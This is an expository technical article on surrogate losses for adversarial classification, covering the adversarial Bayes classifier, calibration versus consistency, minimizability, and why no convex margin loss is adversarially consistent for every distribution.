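# Consistency and calibration of surrogate losses for adversarial classification

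## The adversarial 0-1 loss and the surrogates that replace it

Classification means assigning a label to an input, such as marking an email as spam or a scan as showing a tumour. A program learns to do this from labelled examples, and is usually judged by the share of new inputs it labels wrongly. Researchers have known since 2013 that this measure can be badly misleading for neural networks. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly may fail on copies whose pixels someone has changed by amounts too small to see. These copies are called adversarial examples, and they matter wherever somebody has a reason to fool the classifier.

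A stricter measure is the worst-case error rate, which counts an input as an error if some sufficiently small change to it would produce a wrong label. The two measures differ widely. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites over 99% accuracy without an attacker on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 71% for the state of the art when an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

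Training a network minimizes a surrogate loss, a smoother function than either error rate, in the hope that the error rate will fall too. For the ordinary error rate, a satisfying theory explains when that hope is justified, and the adversarial theory starts from it.

### Scores, labels and the Bayes classifier

The simplest setting has two labels, −1 and +1, and inputs x that are vectors of real numbers. The learner picks a score function f that maps each x to a real number, and the classifier predicts +1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise. (Assigning −1 to a score of exactly 0 is a convention.) The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over the data distribution is the classification risk R(f), or error rate.

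The same input can occur with different labels, so let η(x) be the probability that x has label +1. Predicting +1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η(x). A Bayes classifier therefore predicts +1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and −1 where it is below. Its error rate is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over inputs, and no classifier has a lower one. If η(x) = 0.7, for example, a Bayes classifier is wrong at x with probability 0.3. Where η(x) is exactly 1/2, both labels are equally likely to be wrong, so a problem can have several Bayes classifiers.

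All this is easy because each input is its own little problem: the best label at x doesn't depend on the label anywhere else.

### Why training replaces the 0-1 loss

In practice the learner has a finite sample and doesn't know η. Searching for the f with the fewest errors on that sample is hard for two reasons. First, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the 0-1 loss is a step function whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, so it gives no direction to gradient descent, the method that trains practically all neural networks. Second, no efficient search method works in every case unless P = NP, even for halfspaces (linear classifiers). *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets even slightly more than the half that a constant label already gets right, even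 when a simple "and" of a few yes/no features explains all but a tiny fraction of the examples.

So learners replace the step with a function φ of the margin, the product y f(x), which is positive when the label is right and larger when it is right by more. Such a φ is a margin loss, and its average, the surrogate risk, is what training pushes down. Four are common:

| Loss | φ(α) | Best score α when P(+1) = η | C*(η) |
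|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | +1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(kα), k > 0 | none (±∞ in the limit) | 2 min(η, 1 − η) |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. All three are convex, meaning that a chord between two points on the graph never lies below the graph. If the scores are linear in the model's parameters, a convex φ makes the surrogate risk convex in those parameters, so efficient algorithms can find its minimum. The sigmoid loss, a smoothed step function, is not convex because it levels off for very negative margins, where a convex loss would keep increasing.

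The last two columns come from the conditional risk, the expected loss at a single input. If the label there is +1 with probability η and the score is α, the expected loss is

C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α),

and C*(η) is the smallest value that any α can give it. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out the hinge, exponential and sigmoid rows, and the logistic row follows from setting a derivative to zero. Take the exponential loss at η = 0.7. The best score is about 0.42, with conditional risk about 0.917. A score of 0 has conditional risk 1, and a negative score has more than that. Minimizing the surrogate at this input therefore yields a positive score and the label +1, just as the Bayes classifier would.

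In every row, C*(1/2) equals φ(0), so a score of 0 minimizes the conditional risk at any input where the labels are equally likely. This is harmless when there is no adversary.

A surrogate loss φ is consistent if, for every distribution of the data, every sequence of functions that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the classification risk to its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex φ is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) is negative. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition.

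The reason can be seen at a single input. When φ is differentiable at 0, the slope of C(η, α) at α = 0 is (2η − 1) φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has lower conditional risk than a score of 0. By convexity, the conditional risk is then at least φ(0) for every score of 0 or less. Their risk thus exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount, and any sequence of scores whose risk approaches the minimum must eventually be positive. Extending this to a whole distribution requires a further argument but no further condition on φ.

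The slope argument fails when the loss has a kink at 0. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is convex and decreasing. For every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly 0. Small scores of either sign then come arbitrarily close to the minimum, so a nearly minimal expected loss does not guarantee that the score's sign matches the more likely label.

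### The adversarial 0-1 loss

An adversary who knows the classifier and the true label y can change each input x before the classifier sees it. Given a norm to measure distance and a perturbation radius ε, the adversary may replace x with any x′ in the closed ball ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. With the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, every pixel can change by up to ε at once. The true label stays y throughout the ball, so this setup fits only perturbations that don't change the correct answer.

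The adversarial 0-1 loss at (x, y) is 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label at some point of the ball, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the data is the adversarial classification risk, R^ε(f). At ε = 0 this is the ordinary risk, and it never decreases as ε grows, because a larger ball gives the adversary more points to choose from.

If x is so close to the decision boundary that its ball contains points with both predicted labels, the adversarial loss at x is 1 whichever label x carries. Without an adversary, the expected loss at x would be either η or 1 − η. Every decision boundary therefore lies within a strip of width 2ε where the expected adversarial loss is 1.

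The adversarial 0-1 loss is as hard to train on as the ordinary one because it is also a step function. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that minimizing it is NP-hard for most function classes a learner might choose.

### The supremum-based surrogate and adversarial training

The natural remedy is to do to the margin loss what the adversary did to the 0-1 loss. The supremum-based surrogate at (x, y) is the largest value of φ(y f(x′)) over the ball:

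sup φ(y f(x′)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Its average over the data is the adversarial surrogate risk.

This expression simplifies when φ is non-increasing, as all four losses in the table are. Let m be the infimum of the margins y f(x′) over the ball. Every margin in the ball is at least m, so every loss is at most φ(m). Some margins are arbitrarily close to m, so by the continuity of φ, some losses are arbitrarily close to φ(m). The surrogate therefore equals φ(m), the ordinary margin loss at the worst margin. For continuous f, and ignoring ties at zero, the adversarial 0-1 loss is likewise the ordinary 0-1 loss at the worst margin, so the two differ only in the function applied to m.

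If f(x) = w·x + b and the ball is Euclidean, the adversary does best by moving x a distance ε in the direction −yw, so m = y f(x) − ε‖w‖. The hinge surrogate becomes max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖w‖), which is still convex in w and b. A convex φ is thus as convenient to optimize with an adversary as without one, but no convex loss remains consistent for every distribution once an adversary is present.

Adversarial training tries to minimize this surrogate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, choosing the network's parameters to minimize the expected value of the largest loss in the ball. For each training example, their algorithm increases the loss by taking gradient steps on the input, projecting the result back into the ball after each step (projected gradient descent). It then updates the parameters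 as if the input it found were the training example. They reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

For a neural network, gradient ascent may stop short of the true maximum, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues restarted the ascent from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find much higher losses, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that it cannot rule out isolated maxima. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still credits adversarial training with the strongest robustness in practice among defences without a formal guarantee.

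A trained classifier can be suboptimal because the sample is finite, the function class is too small, or the surrogate was the wrong loss to minimize. To isolate the last cause, the basic theory of surrogate losses assumes that the exact distribution is known, that the supremum can be computed exactly, and that f can be any measurable function (practically any function).

### The best classifier under attack

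An adversarial Bayes classifier minimizes the adversarial classification risk over all measurable classifiers. Finding it is much harder than thresholding η at 1/2. The loss at x depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the ε-ball around x, so changing the label at one point can affect the loss at every input within ε of it, and the risk cannot be minimized separately at each input.

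It isn't obvious that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists, since the risks of a sequence of classifiers might approach an infimum that no classifier attains. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that one exists if at least one of the two classes has a probability density, a condition their original version had omitted. They took a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the infimum, extracted a subsequence whose ε-enlarged regions converge, and showed that the risk of the limit is no higher than the infimum. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, removed the density condition, proving that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists for every distribution.

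A one-dimensional example in Frank's 2024 paper shows how much the adversarial Bayes classifier can differ from the ordinary Bayes classifier. In the example, 90% of the data has label +1 and is spread evenly over the parts of [−1, 1] outside the middle interval [−1/4, 1/4]. The other 10% has label −1 and is spread evenly over the middle interval. The ordinary Bayes classifier labels the middle interval −1 and everything else +1, so it never errs.

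For ε = 0.05, the adversary can make the Bayes classifier misclassify every point within 0.05 of its two boundaries. These points make up 8% of the data, 6% from class +1 and 2% from class −1. Shrinking the −1 region to [−0.2, 0.2] halves the error to 4%, and no classifier does better. The adversary can no longer move any point of class +1 into the −1 region, since none can get more than 0.05 inside the old boundary. The 4% that remains consists of the class −1 points within 0.1 of the old boundary. For ε up to 1/8, the best −1 region is always the middle interval cut back by ε on each side. At ε = 1/8 the remaining interval is only 2ε wide, so the adversary can push every point except its centre out of it. From that value on, labelling the whole line +1 is optimal, which misclassifies the 10% of the data in class −1.

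With overlapping classes, the boundary can shift less drastically. Let class −1 have density (1 + x)/6 and class +1 density (1 − x)/3 on [−1, 1]. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 1/3, where the densities are equal. Under attack, a boundary at b misclassifies class +1 points above b − ε and class −1 points below b + ε. The best boundary is b = (1 + ε)/3, where the density of class +1 at b − ε equals the density of class −1 at b + ε. Frank computes the resulting risk as (2/9)(1 + ε)². Labelling everything +1 has risk 1/3 at every ε, because a constant label has no boundary to push an input across. The constant classifier therefore has the lower risk once ε exceeds √(3/2) − 1, about 0.22. At ε = 0.3, the Bayes boundary would misclassify about 38% of the data.

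The best classifier under attack can be the same as the best one without an attack. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same variance, the midpoint between the means is the best boundary in both cases, as long as ε is at most half the distance between the means.

Adversarial training looks for functions with a low adversarial surrogate risk and does not minimize the adversarial classification risk directly. The main question is therefore which losses φ and data distributions guarantee that driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the adversarial classification risk to its minimum.

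## Consistency and calibration, and how attacks separate them

Consistency guarantees that minimizing the surrogate risk over a whole data distribution also minimizes the error rate, which is what someone training a classifier wants. Calibration is the same guarantee at a single input, and it is far easier to check because it takes only a little calculus on the conditional risk. Without an adversary the two are equivalent, so the classical theory could work almost entirely with single inputs. Under attack, the loss at one input also depends on the classifier's outputs at nearby inputs, and the two are no longer equivalent.

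### The definitions

The definitions follow Ingo Steinwart's 2007 paper *How to Compare Different Loss Functions and Their Risks*, which Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) adapted to attacks in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. A loss is written L(x, y, f), with the whole function f as an argument, because an adversarial loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball around x. Let L₁ be a target loss, such as the 0-1 loss, and L₂ a surrogate. Let R₁(f) and R₂(f) be their averages over a distribution P, and let R₁* and R₂* be the infima of these risks over all measurable f.

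The surrogate is consistent for P if, for every sequence of measurable functions f₁, f₂, …,

R₂(fₙ) → R₂* implies R₁(fₙ) → R₁*.

It is simply called consistent if this holds for every P. An equivalent definition, without sequences, is that for every ξ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every f with excess surrogate risk at most δ has excess target risk at most ξ. Both definitions use functions whose surrogate risk is close to the infimum, because an exact minimizer may not exist. For example, if the classes are cleanly separated, the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow and never reaches its infimum of 0.

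Adversarial consistency is the case in which L₁ is the adversarial 0-1 loss and L₂ is the supremum-based surrogate. (It isn't obvious that the supremum over a ball is measurable, so that one can average it at all. Meunier and colleagues prove that it is, in a sense slightly weaker than the usual one but good enough for taking averages.)

Calibration replaces the risk with the conditional risk, which for a general loss L is

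C(x, η, f) = η L(x, +1, f) + (1 − η) L(x, −1, f),

and C*(x, η) is its infimum over all measurable f. Write C₁ and C₂ for the two losses. The surrogate is calibrated if, for every ξ > 0, every η between 0 and 1 and every x, there is a δ > 0 such that for all f

C₂(x, η, f) − C₂*(x, η) ≤ δ implies C₁(x, η, f) − C₁*(x, η) ≤ ξ.

The surrogate loss is uniformly calibrated if a single δ, depending only on ξ, works for all x and η. Here η is a number that need not equal η(x) for any actual data distribution, so calibration is a property of the two losses alone.

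Steinwart checks calibration by fixing η and ξ and taking the infimum of the excess surrogate risk over all scores whose excess target risk is at least ξ. As a function of ξ, this infimum is the calibration function, and the surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is positive for every η and every ξ > 0. Steinwart and Christmann compute it for the hinge loss in their textbook chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions*. A score of the wrong sign has an excess 0-1 risk of |2η − 1|. Its excess hinge risk is smallest near 0, where it also approaches |2η − 1|. At η = 0.7, for example, a score of 0 has hinge risk 1, against a minimum of 0.6. For any δ below ξ, an excess hinge risk below δ therefore guarantees an excess 0-1 risk below ξ, whatever η is, so the hinge loss is uniformly calibrated. For the squared loss (1 − α)², the smallest excess risk of a wrong-sign score approaches (2η − 1)², so δ has to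 be below ξ².

### Why single inputs are enough without an adversary

Without an adversary, someone who knows the distribution can pick the best score at each input separately, because a measurable function can take any value at x regardless of its values elsewhere. Steinwart and Christmann prove this as a lemma: the smallest risk is the average, over inputs, of the smallest conditional risk,

R* = E[C*(x, η(x))].

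The risk of any f is the average of its conditional risks, each of which is at least its minimum, so the risk is at least the right-hand side. For the other direction, we can pick at every x a score whose conditional risk is within 1/n of the minimum. The resulting function has a risk within 1/n of the right-hand side, and n can be arbitrarily large. A selection theorem from measure theory lets us pick the scores so that this function is measurable.

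Subtracting the lemma's equation from the risk of f shows that the excess risk of f is the average of its excess conditional risks. Calibration then implies consistency. Suppose the surrogate is uniformly calibrated, fix ξ, and take the corresponding δ. Let f have excess surrogate risk at most δξ. Its excess conditional surrogate risk is non-negative and averages at most δξ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds δ with probability at most ξ. The excess conditional 0-1 risk is at most 1 on the inputs where this happens and, by calibration, at most ξ on all others, so the excess classification risk of f is at most 2ξ.

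The same conclusion holds if δ varies with the input, but the argument needs slightly more measure theory. For a continuous margin loss without an adversary, calibration, uniform calibration and consistency are equivalent. Meunier and colleagues credit this theorem to Zhang, to Bartlett and colleagues, and to Steinwart.

### Two points at distance ε

Suppose a distribution puts 60% of its probability on a point x₁ with label +1 and 40% on a point x₂ with label −1, exactly ε away from x₁. The label at each point is certain, so η is 1 at x₁ and 0 at x₂.

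Either point on its own is easy. A function that is positive on the whole ball around x₁ has adversarial 0-1 loss 0 there, and a function that is negative on the whole ball around x₂ has loss 0 there. The best conditional risk is 0 at both points, and so is its average. But x₂ lies in both balls, and no function is both positive and negative at x₂. Every classifier therefore loses at least one of the two points to the adversary. The best it can do is to give up the lighter one, by labelling everything +1, and the best adversarial classification risk is 0.4. (The conflict persists up to a distance of 2ε, since the midpoint then still lies in both balls.)

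Meunier and colleagues show that the conditional problem misses this conflict for every continuous margin loss. Their Proposition 2.2 states that the best conditional risk at an input is the same with and without the adversary:

inf over f of [η sup φ(f(x′)) + (1 − η) sup φ(−f(x′))] = inf over α of [η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)],

where both suprema run over the ball around x. The left side cannot be smaller, because x is itself a point of the ball, so the worst loss in the ball is at least the loss at x. Nor can it be larger, because f may be constant on the ball, and against a constant function the adversary gains nothing by moving. The same holds for the 0-1 loss. The averaged best conditional risk is therefore the ordinary Bayes error rate, whatever ε is.

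The best adversarial risk is usually higher than the averaged conditional minimum. In Frank's example of two overlapping classes with linear densities, the best adversarial risk is (2/9)(1 + ε)². An adversary with ε = 0.1 raises it from 22.2% to 26.9%, while the averaged conditional minimum stays at 22.2%, so even the adversarial Bayes classifier has an average excess conditional risk of 4.7 percentage points.

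The Markov argument needs a small excess surrogate risk to make the excess conditional risk small at nearly all inputs, and under attack that is false even for an exact minimizer. In the two-point example, the constant function +1 has an adversarial hinge loss of 0 at x₁ and 2 at x₂, so its risk is 0.8. No function has a lower risk. Since x₂ lies in both balls, a function with score s at x₂ has a loss of at least φ(s) at x₁ and at least φ(−s) at x₂. Its risk is therefore at least 0.6 φ(s) + 0.4 φ(−s), which for the hinge loss is never below 0.8. The constant function is thus optimal, but its excess conditional risk at x₂ is 2, because a score of −1 throughout the ball around x₂ would reduce the loss there to 0. The premise of calibration fails at x₂, so calibration gives no information about 40% of the data.

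The expression 0.6 φ(s) + 0.4 φ(−s) is the conditional risk of a single input whose probability of label +1 is 0.6. The data contain no such input, but the adversary creates one by moving the +1 point onto the −1 point at x₂, which stays in place. After the attack, the labels at x₂ are uncertain and the best 0-1 risk there is 0.4, which is also the best adversarial 0-1 risk for the whole problem. We can therefore still analyze the risk input by input, provided we use the attacked distribution. Later consistency proofs build on this.

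In this example, minimizing the adversarial hinge risk also minimizes the adversarial classification risk, because any sequence of functions whose adversarial hinge risk tends to 0.8 is eventually positive on the ball around x₁. The example refutes the old proof but leaves open whether calibrated losses are consistent.

### Calibration as a necessary condition

Consistency still implies calibration under attack. Suppose a surrogate is consistent for every distribution. Then it is consistent for the distribution that puts all its probability on one input x, with label +1 with probability η and label −1 otherwise. With or without an attack, the risk of f under that distribution is the conditional risk C(x, η, f), so consistency for that distribution is exactly the calibration condition at x and η. Since x and η were arbitrary, the surrogate is calibrated.

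This makes negative results easier to prove, because one input and one value of η where calibration fails are enough to rule out a loss. It does not help prove positive results, and it applies only to surrogates that must work for every distribution. A loss that is not calibrated can still be consistent for the distribution in a particular application.

### Minimizability

The two-point example lacks a property that Steinwart calls minimizability. A loss is minimizable for a distribution P and a hypothesis class H if, for every tolerance t > 0, a single function in H has conditional risk within t of the smallest achievable in H at almost every input. If the smallest risk is finite, minimizability makes it equal to the average of the smallest conditional risks, and the earlier proof used only this equality. Steinwart proved that a calibrated surrogate is consistent for P if the surrogate and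 the target loss are both minimizable for P and the target loss is bounded, or nearly so. The 0-1 loss is bounded. The calibration need not be uniform, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) relies on the weaker, non-uniform kind for its consistency results.

Without an adversary, and with all measurable functions allowed, minimizability always holds by the selection argument above, so it did not have to be checked in the classical setting. With an adversary, it can fail because the losses at two inputs can depend on the same scores, so that no function minimizes both, as with x₁ and x₂. It can also fail without an adversary if the hypothesis class is restricted. If H contains only constant functions, no function in H classifies both points above correctly, however far apart they are, and the best risk is again 0.4, while the average of the pointwise minima is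 0. Studies of linear models under attack face both problems. Meunier and colleagues thought such studies premature for roughly this reason, since the link between calibration and consistency within a class is unclear even without attacks.

The difference between the best risk and the average of the best conditional risks is now called the minimizability gap. In the two-point example, the gap is 0.4 for the adversarial 0-1 loss and 0.8 for the hinge surrogate.

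Minimizability does hold under attack in one important case, when some classifier has an adversarial risk of 0. The classes are then far enough apart that the ε-balls around inputs from different classes do not overlap. Meunier and colleagues prove that for such distributions every margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, including convex ones, is adversarially consistent. For the hinge loss, this follows because the adversarial hinge loss is never below the adversarial 0-1 loss and its smallest risk here is 0, so driving its risk to the minimum also drives the adversarial error rate to 0. The result does not cover distributions whose classes come within distance 2ε of each other.

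Awasthi and colleagues relaxed the theorem slightly by requiring the surrogate to be minimizable only up to some error. The guarantee then holds down to a level of accuracy set by that error. The target loss must still be exactly minimizable, which is the harder of the two conditions to meet for the adversarial 0-1 loss.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) claimed that calibration implies consistency for linear models under attack, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum that names minimizability as the missing condition. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) also notes that calibration does not imply adversarial consistency without assumptions on the distribution. A general proof of consistency over all measurable functions therefore could not rely on Steinwart's theorem. Frank and Niles-Weed later found one for losses with C*(1/2) < φ(0).

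### A score of exactly zero

A classifier has to assign some label to a score of 0. It hardly matters which label, but it does matter whether the 0-1 loss uses it. Under one definition that does, the loss is 1 if the sign of f(x) differs from y, with sign(0) fixed as either +1 or −1. Another common definition sets the loss to 1 whenever y f(x) ≤ 0. This stricter version counts a score of 0 as an error for both labels.

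The strict definition is harmless in most calculations, but Meunier and colleagues give an example where it matters. Put all the probability on one input, with both labels equally likely. Any classifier that commits to a label has risk 1/2. For a convex φ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0), so the function that is 0 everywhere minimizes the surrogate risk. The strict definition counts 0 as an error for both labels, so this function has classification risk 1, when the best possible is 1/2. Hence no convex loss is consistent under the strict definition, even without an adversary. But Bartlett and colleagues proved that the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are all consistent, so the classical theory cannot be using the strict definition. Steinwart and Christmann define the loss through the sign instead.

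The problem also arises near ties. At η = 0.51, a score of 0 has an excess hinge risk of 0.02. Its excess 0-1 risk is at most 0.02 if 0 counts as a definite label, but 0.51 if 0 counts as an error for both classes.

Meunier and colleagues make this criticism of both papers by Awasthi's group and the paper by Bao and colleagues. All three use the strict version for the adversarial loss, which Meunier and colleagues argue makes results inaccurate. Bao and colleagues mix the two versions, because their plain 0-1 loss sets sign(0) to +1 while their robust loss counts a score of 0 as an error for either label. The criticism of the definition is fair, but how much it affects the conclusions varies from result to result.

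Over all measurable functions, positive results for the strict loss also hold for the sign-based loss. The strict loss is never smaller than the sign-based loss, and the best achievable risk is the same for both, since one can replace any f by the function that equals +1 or −1 according to f's predicted label, which never scores 0. So the excess risk under the strict loss is always at least as large as under the sign-based loss.

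Bao and colleagues found that no convex loss is calibrated for linear functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1 under Euclidean perturbations, and this result holds under either definition. The adversary can change the score by up to ε in either direction, so if the score is strictly between −ε and ε, the ball around x contains points with strictly positive scores and points with strictly negative ones. Such a score is an error for both labels under either definition. The definitions disagree only when |f(x)| is exactly ε, and the result depends on scores near 0.

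A theorem by Awasthi and colleagues depends more on the definition. It states that a supremum-based surrogate with a convex, non-increasing φ is never calibrated within H if H contains the zero function and, for every ball, a function positive on it and a function negative on it. The class of constant functions meets these requirements. But an adversary cannot change the value of a constant function, so with a definite label for 0 the hinge loss is calibrated within this class, just as it is without attacks. The theorem as stated therefore needs the strict definition. In its main application, to one-layer networks, these convex surrogates are not calibrated under either definition. A one-layer network can compute c w·x for any small c > 0 by combining two units, and if w is perpendicular to x, this function takes both signs in every ball around x. As c shrinks, its conditional surrogate risk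 at η = 1/2 approaches φ(0), the minimum, while its adversarial 0-1 loss stays at 1 for both labels.

The same device works for the class of all measurable functions. For this class, Meunier and colleagues use sign(0) = +1 throughout and still find that no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated.

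## Why no convex margin loss is consistent for every distribution

Consistency for every distribution implies calibration, and no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated. Therefore, for any radius ε > 0, no convex margin loss, including the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, is adversarially consistent for every distribution. The proof uses only an elementary fact about convex functions and an adversary who can reach a point where the score has the opposite sign.

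### When the labels tie, a score of zero is optimal

Take an input whose two labels are equally likely. Its conditional risk at score α is the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). Since 0 is the midpoint between α and −α, and a convex function at a midpoint is never higher than the average of its values at the two ends,

½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) ≥ φ(0).

When the two labels are equally likely, a score of 0 has conditional risk φ(0), which is the minimum for every convex φ, so C*(1/2) = φ(0). The same is true of convex losses such as (1 − α)² that rise again for large margins.

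A convex function on the whole real line is continuous, so φ(1/n) and φ(−1/n) both approach φ(0) as n grows. Scores of 1/n and −1/n are therefore nearly optimal at a tie but predict opposite labels. This does no harm without an adversary, because a function that jumps between 1/n and −1/n from one input to the next still has an error rate of exactly 1/2 on such data.

With an adversary, the error rate at x is 1 instead of 1/2 when the ball around x contains scores of both signs.

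### Two identical classes

Meunier and colleagues combined these steps in an example with a single input and both labels equally likely. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted the example to data spread over a region. In their version, the two classes are equally likely, both are uniform on the same ball of radius R, and ε = 2R. Let f_n equal 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else.

Any two points of the ball are at most 2R apart, so the adversary can move every input to any point of the ball. It moves inputs with label +1 off the centre, where the score is −1/n, and inputs with label −1 to the centre, where the score is 1/n. Every input then has a margin of −1/n, the lowest that f_n allows, so for a non-increasing φ the adversarial surrogate risk of f_n is φ(−1/n).

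For the hinge loss, the adversarial risk of f_n is φ(−1/n) = 1 + 1/n. No function has an adversarial hinge risk below 1, because an attack never lowers the risk, and without an attack the risk is at least C*(1/2) = φ(0) = 1. The risks of f_n therefore tend to the minimum. But the adversary makes f_n wrong on every input, so its adversarial error is 1 for every n, while labelling everything +1 has an error of 1/2. The same happens with the logistic loss, where φ(−1/n) = log(1 + e^(1/n)) tends to log 2, the minimum adversarial risk on this distribution.

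| Function | Adversarial hinge risk | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 2 | 1.313 | 1 |
| f_10 | 1.1 | 0.744 | 1 |
| f_100 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The hinge risk of f_100 is within 1% of the lowest possible value, but its adversarial error is the highest possible.

If a convex loss φ increases somewhere, the surrogate at each input is the larger of φ(1/n) and φ(−1/n). This also tends to φ(0), so the same sequence works.

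The example does not need a radius as large as ε = 2R. Frank later stated it for data in a ball of radius ε, which is enough because every input is then within ε of the centre. The data can spread out further if f_n equals 1/n on a fine grid of points and −1/n elsewhere, since every ε-ball then contains both signs. So when the two classes are identical, no convex loss is consistent at any positive ε, however small ε is compared with the spread of the data.

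### Small scores of mixed sign

Every number in the table stays the same if f_n equals 1/n on a ball of radius r < R around the centre, rather than only at the centre, and −1/n outside that ball. In the plane, with r = R/2, a quarter of the data then has a positive score, so the result does not depend on f_n being positive only on a set of probability zero.

For Euclidean perturbations, the linear function f_n(x) = w·x/n with ‖w‖ = 1 also fails, so the jump from 1/n to −1/n is not the cause either. The adversary can lower any margin by 2R/n, which is enough to change the sign of every score in the ball. The adversarial hinge risk is 1 + 2R/n and the adversarial error is 1. This example relies on weights that shrink towards zero, unlike the negative result of Bao and colleagues. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) credits their work with starting the study of calibration for linear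 models under attack.

All these sequences approach the constant function 0, which minimizes both risks. Its surrogate risk is φ(0). Under the convention for a score of 0, it predicts −1 everywhere, so its adversarial error is 1/2.

For the hinge loss, every exact minimizer is harmless in this way. Let m and M be the lowest and highest scores that the adversary can reach from x, and suppose that they lie between −1 and 1. With equally likely labels, the expected adversarial hinge loss at x is

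½ (1 − m) + ½ (1 + M) = 1 + (M − m)/2.

The loss exceeds its minimum by half the spread of the scores. (Scores outside that range only raise the loss above 1.) An exact minimizer has no spread, so it is constant over everything the adversary can reach and has an adversarial error of 1/2. But a function with an arbitrarily small spread can still change sign, and then its adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 for both labels.

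This is why consistency under attack has to be a statement about sequences. Frank and Niles-Weed show that, without an adversary, a loss is consistent exactly when every minimizer of the surrogate risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimizes the classification risk, so it is enough to look at minimizers. On the two identical classes, the hinge loss passes that test but is still not adversarially consistent. Training stops near a minimum and almost never on it, so users of the theory need to know how near-minimizers behave.

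### Non-convex losses that fail too

The argument uses convexity only to show that a score of 0 is optimal at a tie and that φ is continuous. Any continuous φ with C*(1/2) = φ(0), including some non-convex losses, is therefore also inconsistent on the same distribution.

Meunier and colleagues identify a family of losses for which a score of 0 minimizes the conditional risk at a tie, when both classes are equally likely. These losses have the form φ(α) = λ + ψ(α), where λ is a constant and ψ is an odd function, meaning that ψ(−α) = −ψ(α). The odd parts cancel, so φ(α) + φ(−α) = 2λ for every α, and all scores have the same conditional risk at a tie.

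The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kα), with λ = 1, belongs to this family. So does the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins up to −1 and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1. Both are consistent without an adversary. On the two identical classes, the adversarial sigmoid risk of f_n is 1 + tanh(k/n), which tends to its minimum of 1 while the adversarial error stays at 1.

Unlike the convex losses, the sigmoid and the ramp are bounded, and for large k the sigmoid is close to twice the 0-1 loss except near 0. This resemblance doesn't make the sigmoid consistent, because consistency depends on how the loss at 0 compares with the average loss at two opposite scores. Shifting the sigmoid to the right raises its value at 0 above that average for large scores, so a score of 0 is no longer optimal when the two classes are equally likely. A loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if C*(1/2) < φ(0).

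### How much an artificial example proves

The two classes in this example are identical, so the label is a coin flip at every input and no classifier has an error below 1/2, even without an attack. Frank calls the distribution "fairly atypical", but it rules out a consistency guarantee for all distributions. It also rules out any inequality, valid for all distributions, that bounds the excess adversarial error by a function of the excess surrogate risk that vanishes at zero. A convex loss can still be consistent for a particular distribution, as it is when some classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.

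The failure does not need noisy labels, because the attack alone can create the tie. In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) spread the data evenly over the points −1 and +1, with both labels equally likely at each, and let the adversary move either point onto the other. The example also works if the point −1 always has label −1 and the point +1 always has label +1. Consider a function that scores these points −1/n and 1/n, and every other input somewhere in between. It labels every unperturbed input correctly, but the adversary makes it wrong on every one. Its surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which again tends to the minimum.

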